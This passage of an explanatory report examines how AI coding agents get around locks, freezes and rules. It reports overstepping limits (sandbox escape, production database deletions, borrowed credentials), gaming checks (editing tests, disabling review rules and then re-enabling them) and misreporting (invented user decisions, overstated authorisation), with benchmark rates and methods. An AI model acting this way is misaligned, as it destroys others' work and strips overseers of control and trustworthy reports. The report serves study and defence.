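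*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, covers the obstacles Claude will meet in long tasks, such as a failed test, a denied permission or a confirmation step that causes delay. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid reasoning its way toward whatever conclusion would let it finish, and to be especially careful before deciding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply. Claude may simply report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting a safeguard that does apply.

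This gives an agent an acceptable way to finish its work with the checkout still down. It probably helps more with locks than with tags. A lock's refusal is plainly an obstacle, but an agent that has found another way to store orders may not treat the engineer's label as one.

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. thezvi reports that the revision adds a note that GPT should not get around restrictions "through delegation or indirect action". This is close to a ban on workarounds, though the agent still has to decide what a given tag restricts.

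Several of OpenAI's examples, which Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes, turn on the purpose or limits of an instruction:

- A user asks ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee canceled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.
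- A user lets ChatGPT pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, it must stop anyway.
- A user has asked ChatGPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets. When the user later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT checks first. When the user orders cupcakes for a child's class, it doesn't, because that order isn't the kind the rule was meant to stop.

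In the last example, ChatGPT applies much the same test that an agent should apply to a maintenance tag, but the person who made the rule also gives the order. In the shop, the agent works for the colleague, and the engineer is a third party. The agent reads her label in a tool's reply, and OpenAI tells its models to ignore, by default, instructions they find in web pages and documents. If the agent treats the label the same way, the label has no authority as an instruction.

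The label is still evidence that the agent's work could harm somebody. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of the people affected, who here include the engineer. However, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI has made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle. Users can explicitly override principles at that level, so the colleague could tell the agent to get the checkout working regardless of the effect on other people's work. The side-effects principle would then no longer stop the agent, though other parts of the Spec might.

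OpenAI has good reason to make its models distrust text they find while working, since an attacker could have written it. In another of its examples, a company's internal wiki contains instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights, and the agent should stop and ask. Obeying a maintenance tag carries less risk because the agent only has to wait. If the tag is fake, the agent loses some time, and perhaps some sales, until somebody confirms that it's fake, but if the agent ignores a real tag, the engineer may lose work that she can't recover.

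## How often do agents route around a lock in tests, and what changes the rate?

Researchers have mostly studied this behavior by giving an agent a programming task and write-protecting a file it needs. These tests therefore use a lock rather than a tag, and the lock protects code on a test machine. When the request didn't mention the lock, agents got past or around it in most runs. A warning in the request sometimes greatly reduced the rate and sometimes had no effect, depending on its wording and the model.

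### Bugs in locked files

For a test called CircumEval, Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer planted bugs in FastAPI, a popular framework for building web services, and asked coding agents to fix them. FastAPI comes with tests, short programs that check whether its code gives the right results. In each of eight tasks, the researchers locked one file:

- In five tasks, they locked the source file that contained the bug. The test was correct, but the agent couldn't repair the bug where it was. One of these bugs let the server attach content to a reply that should be empty.
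- In three tasks, they locked the test file, which expected the wrong result. The agent could repair the source, but a correct repair made the test fail.

The agent's job was to fix the bug and get the test to pass, which it couldn't do without getting around the lock. The researchers hoped it would do what it could and then tell the user which file was locked.

The agent didn't have permission to remove the lock, replace the file or become an administrator, though in nearly every run with a locked source file it tried such things first. Agrawal and colleagues counted a run only if the agent then found a way around the lock and the test passed at the end, so the failed attempts alone didn't count.

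The tests used Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, the harnesses developers use. Each agent did each task 30 times with a plain bug report and ten times with each of five other requests. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent made a working detour around the lock, first for a locked source file and then for a locked test.

| Request | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
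|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bug report | 100 / 40 | 89 / 66 | 99 / 94 |
| Pasted error output and "can you fix this?" | 98 / 20 | 94 / 20 | 10 / 0 |
| Plain report plus "Don't edit read only files" | 100 / 3 | 100 / 10 | 46 / 27 |
| Plain report plus a ban on getting access and on workarounds | 24 / 0 | 22 / 3 | 94 / 33 |
| The same ban plus "Report the issue and stop" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Plain report plus a request to stop and report if the bug is in a read-only file | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

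In most of the detours, the agent made a correct repair somewhere the lock didn't cover, so the program behaved as if somebody had edited the locked file. This resembles the shop example, where an agent leaves the orders database alone but still gets the orders into the records. In fewer runs, the agent changed a test it could edit so that the buggy result passed. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as a different problem because the bug was still there.

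The researchers' first scoring program missed one kind of detour entirely because it relied on Git's list of changed files, and the agents had made the change in a folder that Git ignores.

The warning "Don't edit read only files" did nothing to stop the Claude models from working around a locked source file. They commonly interpreted it only as a ban on unlocking the file. When a test was locked instead, the same warning nearly eliminated workarounds by Opus 4.6.

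The stronger ban made GPT-5.4 more likely to work around a locked source file. Its workaround rate rose from 46 to 94 percent, and on one task it went from none of ten runs to all ten. The ban told the agent "do NOT attempt to get access to it and create workarounds", and in some runs the agent read this as a ban on getting access followed by an instruction to create workarounds. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar allows this reading.

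Only the two requests that told the agent to stop and report brought the rate to zero for every model, across 480 runs. Ten runs are too few to judge any single task, since an agent that takes a detour a quarter of the time could get through ten without one. But 480 runs without a detour are strong evidence that the instruction worked on these eight tasks.

The pasted error output contains no warning, yet it cut GPT-5.4's rate of routing around a locked source file from 99 to 10 percent and barely changed the Claude models' rates. The researchers don't know why. Two developers who report the same bug in different ways could therefore see very different behavior from the same agent.

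Agrawal and colleagues then built four similar tasks from Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and ran each agent 20 times per task with a plain request. The Claude models took a detour in at least 80 percent of runs on every task. GPT-5.4 took one in 19 of 20 runs on one task and in no runs on the other three. When the source file was locked, GPT-5.4 took a detour in 99 percent of runs on FastAPI and in none on Datasette.

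This makes any single rate for GPT-5.4 almost meaningless. Runs on the same task tend to have similar results, so 30 runs provide good evidence about that task but little about others. Twelve tasks from two programs are a small sample of the work that agents do. The test also can't separate a model's effect from its harness's, because each harness adds its own instructions and tools.

All three models are now out of date. Anthropic has released its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and then the GPT-6 series.

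### Continuing real coding sessions

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would at work. To make recognition less likely, Lim and Neo based their November 2026 study on 100 real sessions, covering 41 code repositories, from SWE-Chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They cut each session partway through and had another model, the auditor, continue it by writing the user's messages and making up the results of the agent's commands.

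In the locked-file scenario, the auditor discussed a new feature with the agent, then asked the agent to build it. When the agent tried to edit a file it needed, the auditor returned a read-only error. A judge model then read the continuation and decided whether the agent had tried to defeat the lock.

The three agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, routed around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest rate. Many runs began with an attempt to make the file writable. When the obvious methods failed, the agents tried less obvious ones, and one Kimi K3 run tried six ways past the lock.

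In another run, Kimi K3 wrote new files that did what the locked file did and tried to connect the rest of the program to them. The locked file would have stayed unchanged, but the program would no longer have used it. An agent in the shop would do the same by restoring a snapshot to a new database and pointing the checkout at it. In a different run, DeepSeek V4 Pro copied the locked file's contents into a file it could edit and deleted the original.

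These behaviors were common, but Lim and Neo's evidence suggests that most were not drastic. A second, more general judge scored each agent from 1 to 10 on how far it had exceeded what the user authorized. The locked-file sessions averaged below 1.8 for all three models.

Lim and Neo then repeated the 100 sessions with the project rule against unlocking or editing read-only files, which made clear that the lock was deliberate. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to defeat it in any of the 100 sessions, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13. In one of these, Kimi K3 called the rule a "hard constraint" and then concluded "I need to work around it".

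A human check gives some reason to trust the judge. One person reviewed ten of the locked-file sessions without seeing its verdicts, couldn't decide on two, and agreed with it on the other eight. The sessions also seem to have been realistic. Lim and Neo asked a model to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one of which was another real session. It picked the continuations 42 percent of the time, the sessions they came from 43 percent, and scenarios that an auditor invented from scratch 29 percent. Agents said they suspected a test in 3 of the 300 locked-file sessions without the rule, and none was sure.

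The setup was still artificial in other ways. No real file existed, so whether an attempt to remove the lock succeeded depended on what the auditor wrote. None of the agents was a Claude model, but they ran in an imitation of Claude Code and continued work that a Claude model had begun. The GPT-6 series has since replaced GPT-5.6 Terra, and Kimi K3 dates from July 2026.

Lim and Neo also tested a scenario that resembles the route through another account. The agent's login failed while it was publishing code, and a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. This may mean they treat another person's identity more carefully than a locked file, but in some sessions the agent never came across the login.

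### Why the two rates are not comparable

The high rates in these two studies measure different things, so they don't directly confirm each other. Agrawal and colleagues made the lock impossible to remove and counted only workarounds that succeeded. Lim and Neo's judge counted any attempt to make the file writable or to write the same content another way, even if it failed or the agent told the user about it afterwards.

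Nearly every CircumEval run with a locked source file would have counted under Lim and Neo's standard at the first attempt to remove the lock. Many of Lim and Neo's sessions might not have counted under the CircumEval standard, because an agent that made the file writable then edited it directly instead of taking a detour.

The engineer in the shop could stop an agent from removing her lock by taking away its permission, but that wouldn't stop it from restoring the database elsewhere. Only the CircumEval figures measure routing around a lock separately from removing it, and they come from older models and twelve tasks.

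In CircumEval, two models ignored "Don't edit read only files" in every run with a locked source file, while in Lim and Neo's study, a similar rule stopped two other models completely. The newer models may be better at following such rules. But Lim and Neo's rule also explicitly prohibited changing permissions, which many of their agents had tried first. Their rule was also in the project's instructions, while CircumEval put its warning in the user's request. Finding out which difference mattered would require running the same model through both tests.

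### Locked tests, split payments and stated limits

An earlier study, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), shows how much a lock can help when it blocks the most common shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* gave models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written description of the program. The models were told to follow the description, so they could pass the test only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5 took one in 54 percent of tasks on one of the harder sets, even though it was instructed to stop and point out faulty tests.

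Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only. This stopped agents from passing by editing the tests, and was especially effective with Claude Opus 4.1 because editing tests was the main shortcut for Claude models. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of shortcuts. Read-only tests didn't prevent shortcuts that required no edits to the tests, such as writing a program that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

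How much a lock helps therefore depends on which routes an agent would otherwise take. Withdrawing write permission would solve the problem if every agent that wanted to get orders into the shop's records wrote directly to the database. It does much less against an agent that is equally ready to promote the standby database.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions mattered. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 took shortcuts in 92 percent of runs with a loose version and 1 percent with the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was faulty. With the same strict wording, o3 still took shortcuts in 33 percent of runs, and GPT-5 did so in 54 percent on the harder set. An instruction to stop brought the rate to zero in CircumEval, but it doesn't always do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models.

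Some agents also split a forbidden action into permitted ones. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave models a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer and a rule against splitting larger transfers to avoid it. They requested a $2,000 transfer, describing it as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused. With a working transfer tool, it said it would make two transactions and sent $1,000 twice.

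Each transfer was within the limit, but together they had the effect the limit was meant to prevent. The rules explicitly prohibited splitting transfers, so even a literal reading doesn't excuse this. Yu and colleagues give the split transfer only as an illustration and don't report how often it happened. Their headline rate of up to 85 percent covers all violations, including simple attempts to send too much at once. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which are far weaker than current agents. The comparison with the version without tools is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer.

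An agent in the shop may have to work out what the label allows. Qu and colleagues measured the effect of stating such limits explicitly, using 76 pairs of harmless tasks such as cleaning up a folder. The two versions of each task were identical except that one included a passage on what the user had and hadn't authorized. Without that passage, the rate of overstepping rose from 0 to 17.1 percent for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9 to 21.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7.

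This suggests that a tag would work better if it stated its limits, as the engineer's longer label in the previous section does. But the effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. When Qu and colleagues varied other features of the tasks at the same time, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results from the smaller set were also unstable, with MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the passage at 21.1 percent in one repetition and 6.6 percent in another. The tasks covered many kinds of overstepping, such as deleting a file the user hadn't mentioned, so the rates don't measure workarounds alone.

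The harness mattered even more. In a larger set of 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which is more likely to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, also found that the harness accounted for more of the variation than the model did, 56 percent against 21 percent. But OpenHands was the worst harness in that study, with Sonnet 4.6 overstepping in 42.8 percent of runs.

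The follow-up defined overstepping more broadly, counting any unrequested file that an agent added or deleted. It also steered its runs toward the tasks that were causing the most trouble and added pressure to them. Across 10,000 runs, 19.5 percent counted as overstepping. The team describes this figure as how often the tests elicited the behavior, not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use. The same model in the same harness scored 1.1 percent in one study and 42.8 percent in the other, so it would be unwise to use a rate from any of these tests to forecast how a company's own agents will behave.

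### Why agents look for another way

Researchers have suggested several explanations, which could all be partly right.

One possible reason agents route around locks is that training rewards finishing the task. Developers train coding agents partly on problems that a program can check, such as getting a test to pass, and reward the model when it succeeds. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the model is rarely rewarded for fixing a bug, accepting that a test still fails, and reporting the failure. It may then learn to treat anything that keeps a test from passing as an obstacle. Lim and Neo report that Moonshot has similarly speculated that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 excessively proactive.

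This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies trained the same model with and without such rewards. Zhong and colleagues did find that agents took shortcuts slightly more often when they could see which tests had failed and try again, at an average of 38 percent compared with 33 percent. If training does create a habit of persisting, the habit is easy to interrupt, since a single sentence interrupted it in CircumEval.

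Another explanation is that the error looks like a fault to the agent. File permissions are often wrong by accident, and programmers routinely fix them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* includes instructions that reflect the same assumption, advising an agent to try a different approach after a "Permission denied" error. Lim and Neo added their project rule to test this explanation, and two of the three models stopped.

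However, the rule both showed that the lock was deliberate and prohibited the agents from defeating it, so they may have stopped because of the prohibition alone. GPT-5.6 Terra had already recognized one lock as deliberate without the rule and cleared it anyway. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling the agent only that the lock is deliberate, for example by saying that a colleague has locked the file while she works on it. That message would be a maintenance tag, and nobody seems to have tried this version of the test.

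Literal reading explains why "Don't edit read only files" failed with the Claude models. The instruction names one action, and the agents avoided only that. But literal reading doesn't explain why the same models worked around the lock less often when the locked file was a test, even though the request contained the same warning. It also doesn't explain the runs in which Kimi K3 acknowledged the project rule and still tried to defeat the lock.

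A fourth possible explanation is that an agent keeps going when stopping would leave it with nothing to show. This fits the difference between the two kinds of locked file. An agent facing a locked test can still do most of the job by repairing the source and reporting that the test still expects the wrong result, but if the source file is locked, it can only honestly report that it hasn't fixed the bug. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the higher rates with locked source files, though the two groups of tasks also involved different bugs.

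The instruction to stop and report also supports this explanation, because it makes a report count as success. So does another experiment by Zhong and colleagues, which let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's shortcut rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Of the four, this one seems to me the best fit for CircumEval, and it matches the shop closely.

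The colleague asked for a working checkout by 15:00 and didn't say what to do if somebody was using the database, so an agent that reports the label and stops has failed the task as described.

### How far a locked file can stand in for a tag

No published test appears to have put a maintenance tag on live infrastructure and recorded how agents responded. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) came closest. It used simulated tasks in which a policy line, an owner's message or a ticket's status determined whether an action was allowed. Four agents that had read this information still took the forbidden action in 2 to 13 percent of runs. These rates show how often the agents ignored a notice, but not how many agents would look for another route.

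Locked files are a rough substitute for maintenance tags. Some of the differences, though not all, suggest that agents would behave better with a tag. An agent can read a tag before it settles on a plan, whereas a lock interrupts a plan already under way. An agent may also be more careful with customers' orders than with a test copy of some code. The agents in these tests couldn't finish the job by waiting, but a tag usually has an end time, so an agent in the shop could propose reopening the checkout at 16:00.

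Other differences suggest that agents would behave worse in the shop than in CircumEval. Nothing enforces a tag, and a detour is easier to justify because restoring a snapshot or promoting a standby is a documented procedure that the agent may carry out every week. In CircumEval, agents had to find unusual places to put a repair. An outage also puts more pressure on the agent than a routine bug report does.

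The tests also left out the lock's holder. The agent dealt with one user, who wanted the change, and nobody else had work that the change could spoil. If the agent reported the lock, that user could presumably decide what to do about it. In the shop, an agent that stops and reports the engineer's tag may still be told to carry on by the colleague, who can't release it.

The locks in CircumEval came with no stated reason, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a file's owner would have objected to a workaround. The rates therefore measure how often agents went ahead without asking, not how often they would have defeated the purpose of a real tag.

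## What has happened in real use?

Companies and developers have published several detailed accounts of agents overstepping in real work. None of the five most relevant accounts involves a maintenance tag. In one, an OpenAI model bypassed a lock to publish a result that it had instructions to post only inside the company. In two others, at AWS and at a company called PocketOS, agents deleted unprotected live systems. In the remaining two, agents on the coding platform Replit and in a small music app simply broke written rules.

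### A result for Slack that ended up on GitHub

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service.

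The speedrun's own instructions tell participants to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model followed those instructions instead. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks access to outside systems, but after an hour it got past the block and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

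OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already read it, so OpenAI couldn't take the result back. Six successive record submissions cite the request, and they lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports no damage from the disclosure.

The model ignored the instruction about Slack and got around the sandbox. This was closer to a break-in than anything the agent in the shop would need to do, but the two agents are in a similar position because each has a task that seems to conflict with a notice. Under OpenAI's default rule about instructions in documents, the model should have followed the user's instruction. Its mistake is a little easier to understand if whoever assigned the speedrun also seemed to be assigning its rules.

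OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It doesn't say whether this explains the pull request. If it does, an agent could also forget a maintenance tag that it read hours before reaching the database.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and changed how it monitors such runs. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and OpenAI objects that every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The same is true in the shop, where restoring a snapshot and changing the checkout's settings are both routine.

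The new monitor therefore reviews everything the model has done so far in a session for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to keep track of instructions for longer and built new tests based on the incidents.

To check the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and searched other running machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI gives no figures for catches or false alarms, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat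 its original action.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report released with the model, describes how OpenAI monitors the full trajectories of such models, including their written reasoning. OpenAI also blocks internal use of a model until it has gone through an alignment evaluation.

A monitor like this could still miss the problem in the shop. The agent's user is the colleague, who set no limit, and the monitor could detect the workaround only if it had information about the engineer's label.

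### Deletions that nothing blocked

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the system was down for 13 hours. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers had not asked for that approval.

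Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customers got in touch about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Several employees linked a second outage to another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

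The two accounts of the December event are compatible. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro could delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources describe why it did. Amazon's public statement doesn't address whether the agent chose deletion. The comparison with other tools is only partly convincing, since an ordinary tool with too many permissions deletes an environment when somebody tells it to, not because it has concluded that this would fix a fault. But permissions are what a company can correct most reliably, and AWS has since required peer review for access to production systems.

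Neither account mentions a notice or a refusal, so Kiro doesn't seem to have ignored a limit or worked around one. The approval that might have stopped it was missing. The case shows that an agent may choose to rebuild something as a repair without any tag prompting it to.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. According to Crane's account in Financial Express, the agent was doing a routine task when it came across a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine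 seconds.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway couldn't say at first whether it could recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

Railway published its own explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately, and customers couldn't undo it. As with the shared folder on Azure, the protection depended on which interface the request came through. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Abdelwahab also concedes that the token had the widest possible access and that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious.

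No tag, freeze or lock protected the production volume, so the agent had none to get around. But nobody had given it a credential for this purpose, and it found one elsewhere, which makes PocketOS a real example of the route through another account. Neither report of the incident suggests that the agent knew about the website's 48-hour delay, so there is no reason to think it chose the other interface to avoid the delay. Agents rarely borrowed a colleague's login in Lim and Neo's tests, but PocketOS shows how much damage an agent can do with borrowed access.

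### Written rules that agents ignored

Of the five cases, the one at Replit comes closest to a maintenance tag, though the agent broke the restriction directly instead of working around it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's agent and had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin later recovered the data by hand.

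The freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced, and the agent acted directly on what the freeze covered. A lock on the database would have stopped it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with measures of that kind, including automatic separation of development and customer databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures suit an agent that ignores a notice, but not one that obeys the notice and reaches the same effect another way.

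*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that skipped a release process. Meiklejohn runs an app for live music fans that should mark each concert as live when it starts. On April 2, 2026, a band was already on stage, but the app still listed the show as scheduled. Meiklejohn told Claude Code that the show was happening and the app wasn't working. The agent changed the show's status directly in the production database.

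The project required all database changes to go through migrations, which are scripts that developers release with the rest of the code, and Meiklejohn had told the agent this several times. The manual change made the show appear as live, as Meiklejohn wanted, but it also removed the only chance to check whether the repaired code worked, because there was no longer a waiting show for the code to update. The same feature failed three more times that evening.

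This agent ignored a rule too. It went around the release process to get the result its user wanted, and the rule prohibited exactly what it did, so it wasn't exploiting a gap in the wording. The agent in the shop might do something similar at 14:55, with the checkout still down and a colleague waiting.

By early April, Meiklejohn's incident log had 64 entries. In 19 of them, the agent had broken a rule it already had, and in 31 it had released something without testing it. (An entry can belong to more than one category.) The agent entered the incidents itself, at Meiklejohn's request, and they all come from one project. The log doesn't record how many sessions went well, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

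In Meiklejohn's account, an agent used administrator rights to bypass automatic checks that were failing. Meiklejohn nevertheless concludes that only automatic checks work, because an agent "will comply with a wall" but "will walk around a sign". The bypass shows that it is too optimistic to expect agents to comply with automatic checks.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

In three of these cases, the user asked the agent for an explanation. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed, and Meiklejohn's agent wrote that it had put urgency ahead of the rules. News reports covered the first two explanations at length.

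Agents' explanations after the fact are poor evidence of why they acted as they did. When an angry user asks a language model why it deleted a database, it writes an answer that fits the conversation, which may not match what led to the deletion. Replit's agent was also wrong about a simpler fact. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then got the data back.

Meiklejohn's theory about urgency has slightly better support because it also draws on the agent's behavior. Meiklejohn repeatedly saw the agent skip reviews and tests after being told that something was broken in production. But Meiklejohn did not compare these cases with similar faults reported to the agent without time pressure.

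### How often it happens in real sessions

These five cases became public because somebody lost data, talked to a reporter or chose to publish, so they don't show how common such behavior is. They may also underrepresent workarounds, which the person who placed the tag is less likely to notice than a direct violation.

The research lab Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the SWE-Chat collection and some from its own staff. It used a judge model to check each session for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. The judge model also checked for misrepresented success, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. Transluce then had a second model generate arguments against every severe verdict to filter out false alarms.

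Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9 percent of sessions and severe misrepresentation in 1.8 percent. Transluce counted a case as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, so these figures exclude milder cases. At this rate, a team that runs 50 such sessions a day would have about one severe case of evasion every day.

In one session, an agent finished changes to a project that required an approving review and a passing automatic check before anyone could add code to the main version. The agent turned both requirements off, added its code, and turned them back on. The project's release system then automatically deployed the unreviewed code. The agent had removed the requirements rather than worked around them, but anyone who checked the settings later would have found them in place, as the engineer finds her tag where she left it.

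An agent's false report could also hurt a tag's holder, because other people may rely on it. In another session, an agent used a faulty tool to ask its user a series of questions, and every answer came back empty. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. If an agent in the shop similarly invented the engineer's approval, the colleague would have no reason to check with her.

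The 1.9 percent depends heavily on whose sessions were in the data. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. The category also includes many actions unrelated to another person's maintenance, such as turning off tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar behavior in their own models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In one example, it tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it is aware that such actions are transgressive as it takes them. If that is right, clearer tags won't prevent all such cases, because not all of them result from the model misunderstanding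 what people want.

In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, which are small programs that allow or refuse an agent's actions. The model sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorized.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol continued OpenAI staff's coding sessions from the same points. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use, though it describes the absolute rates as low. It never observed Sol at level 4, which it reserves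 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

OpenAI attributes much of this to eagerness to finish and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything nobody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. An agent that reads the engineer's label this way would leave the tagged database alone but assume it may act on the standby.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user authorized Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and cleaned those up instead, stopping work in progress on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. In another example, Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running, much as the PocketOS agent had used a token from an unrelated file. OpenAI cautions that its staff use the model differently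 from its customers, so the results are better evidence of risks inside the company than outside it.

### Why the field rates are so much lower than the test rates

In the locked-file tests, agents tried to get past the lock in around nine sessions out of ten, while Transluce found severe evasion in about one session in fifty. These results are compatible, mainly because every agent in the tests faced a lock, whereas in most real sessions nothing blocks the agent from finishing its task. Transluce notes that many of its sessions didn't call for any monitoring or review, so the agent had nothing to evade.

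The field rate is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of sessions in which a limit gets in the agent's way, the share of those in which the agent gets past it, and the share of those that an observer recognizes and counts. Nobody has published the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose a limit gets in the way in 4 percent of sessions, agents get past it in 80 percent of those, and the observer counts 60 percent of the results as severe. The field rate would then be 1.9 percent, even though agents usually got past the limit when it was in their way.

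The studies also count different things. Lim and Neo counted any attempt to defeat the lock, however mild, and many of these probably would not have met Transluce's standard for a severe case. OpenAI graded only the last turn of each continued session, and an agent has many more chances to overstep in a long session than in a single turn.

Real users can also give an agent an honest way to finish by fixing a permission, explaining why a file is locked, or telling the agent to leave that part of the job for later. Some users may welcome a shortcut. In one session that Transluce examined, the agent repeatedly overrode a project's protections and the user only asked for more changes, which may have been tacit consent.

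The field rates probably leave out some cases as well. Transluce's judge called a case severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, and its researchers found it harder to catch an agent that leaves something out than one that does something wrong. Working around a tag is especially easy to miss when the harm comes later, as with the partner websites' queue, because the transcript may end before the orders reach the engineer's records.

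The low field rate is therefore not very reassuring for the engineer. It describes an average session, but her tag blocks work that an agent has to finish by a deadline. The tests are closer to her situation, even though they used locked files rather than tags.

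## How do energy-isolation rules decide how far a lockout must reach?

The engineer in the shop put a notice on one database, but orders could reach her records by several routes. A mechanic working inside a machine has a similar problem, because electricity, compressed air, gravity and neighboring equipment could each move it. Safety rules therefore start with the place where she will put her hands. She lists everything that could supply energy to that place, then blocks each source. NHS Lothian's *Planning and Performing Suitable Isolations* (2023), a Scottish health board's procedure for pressure systems, defines isolation as a secure separation from every source of energy.

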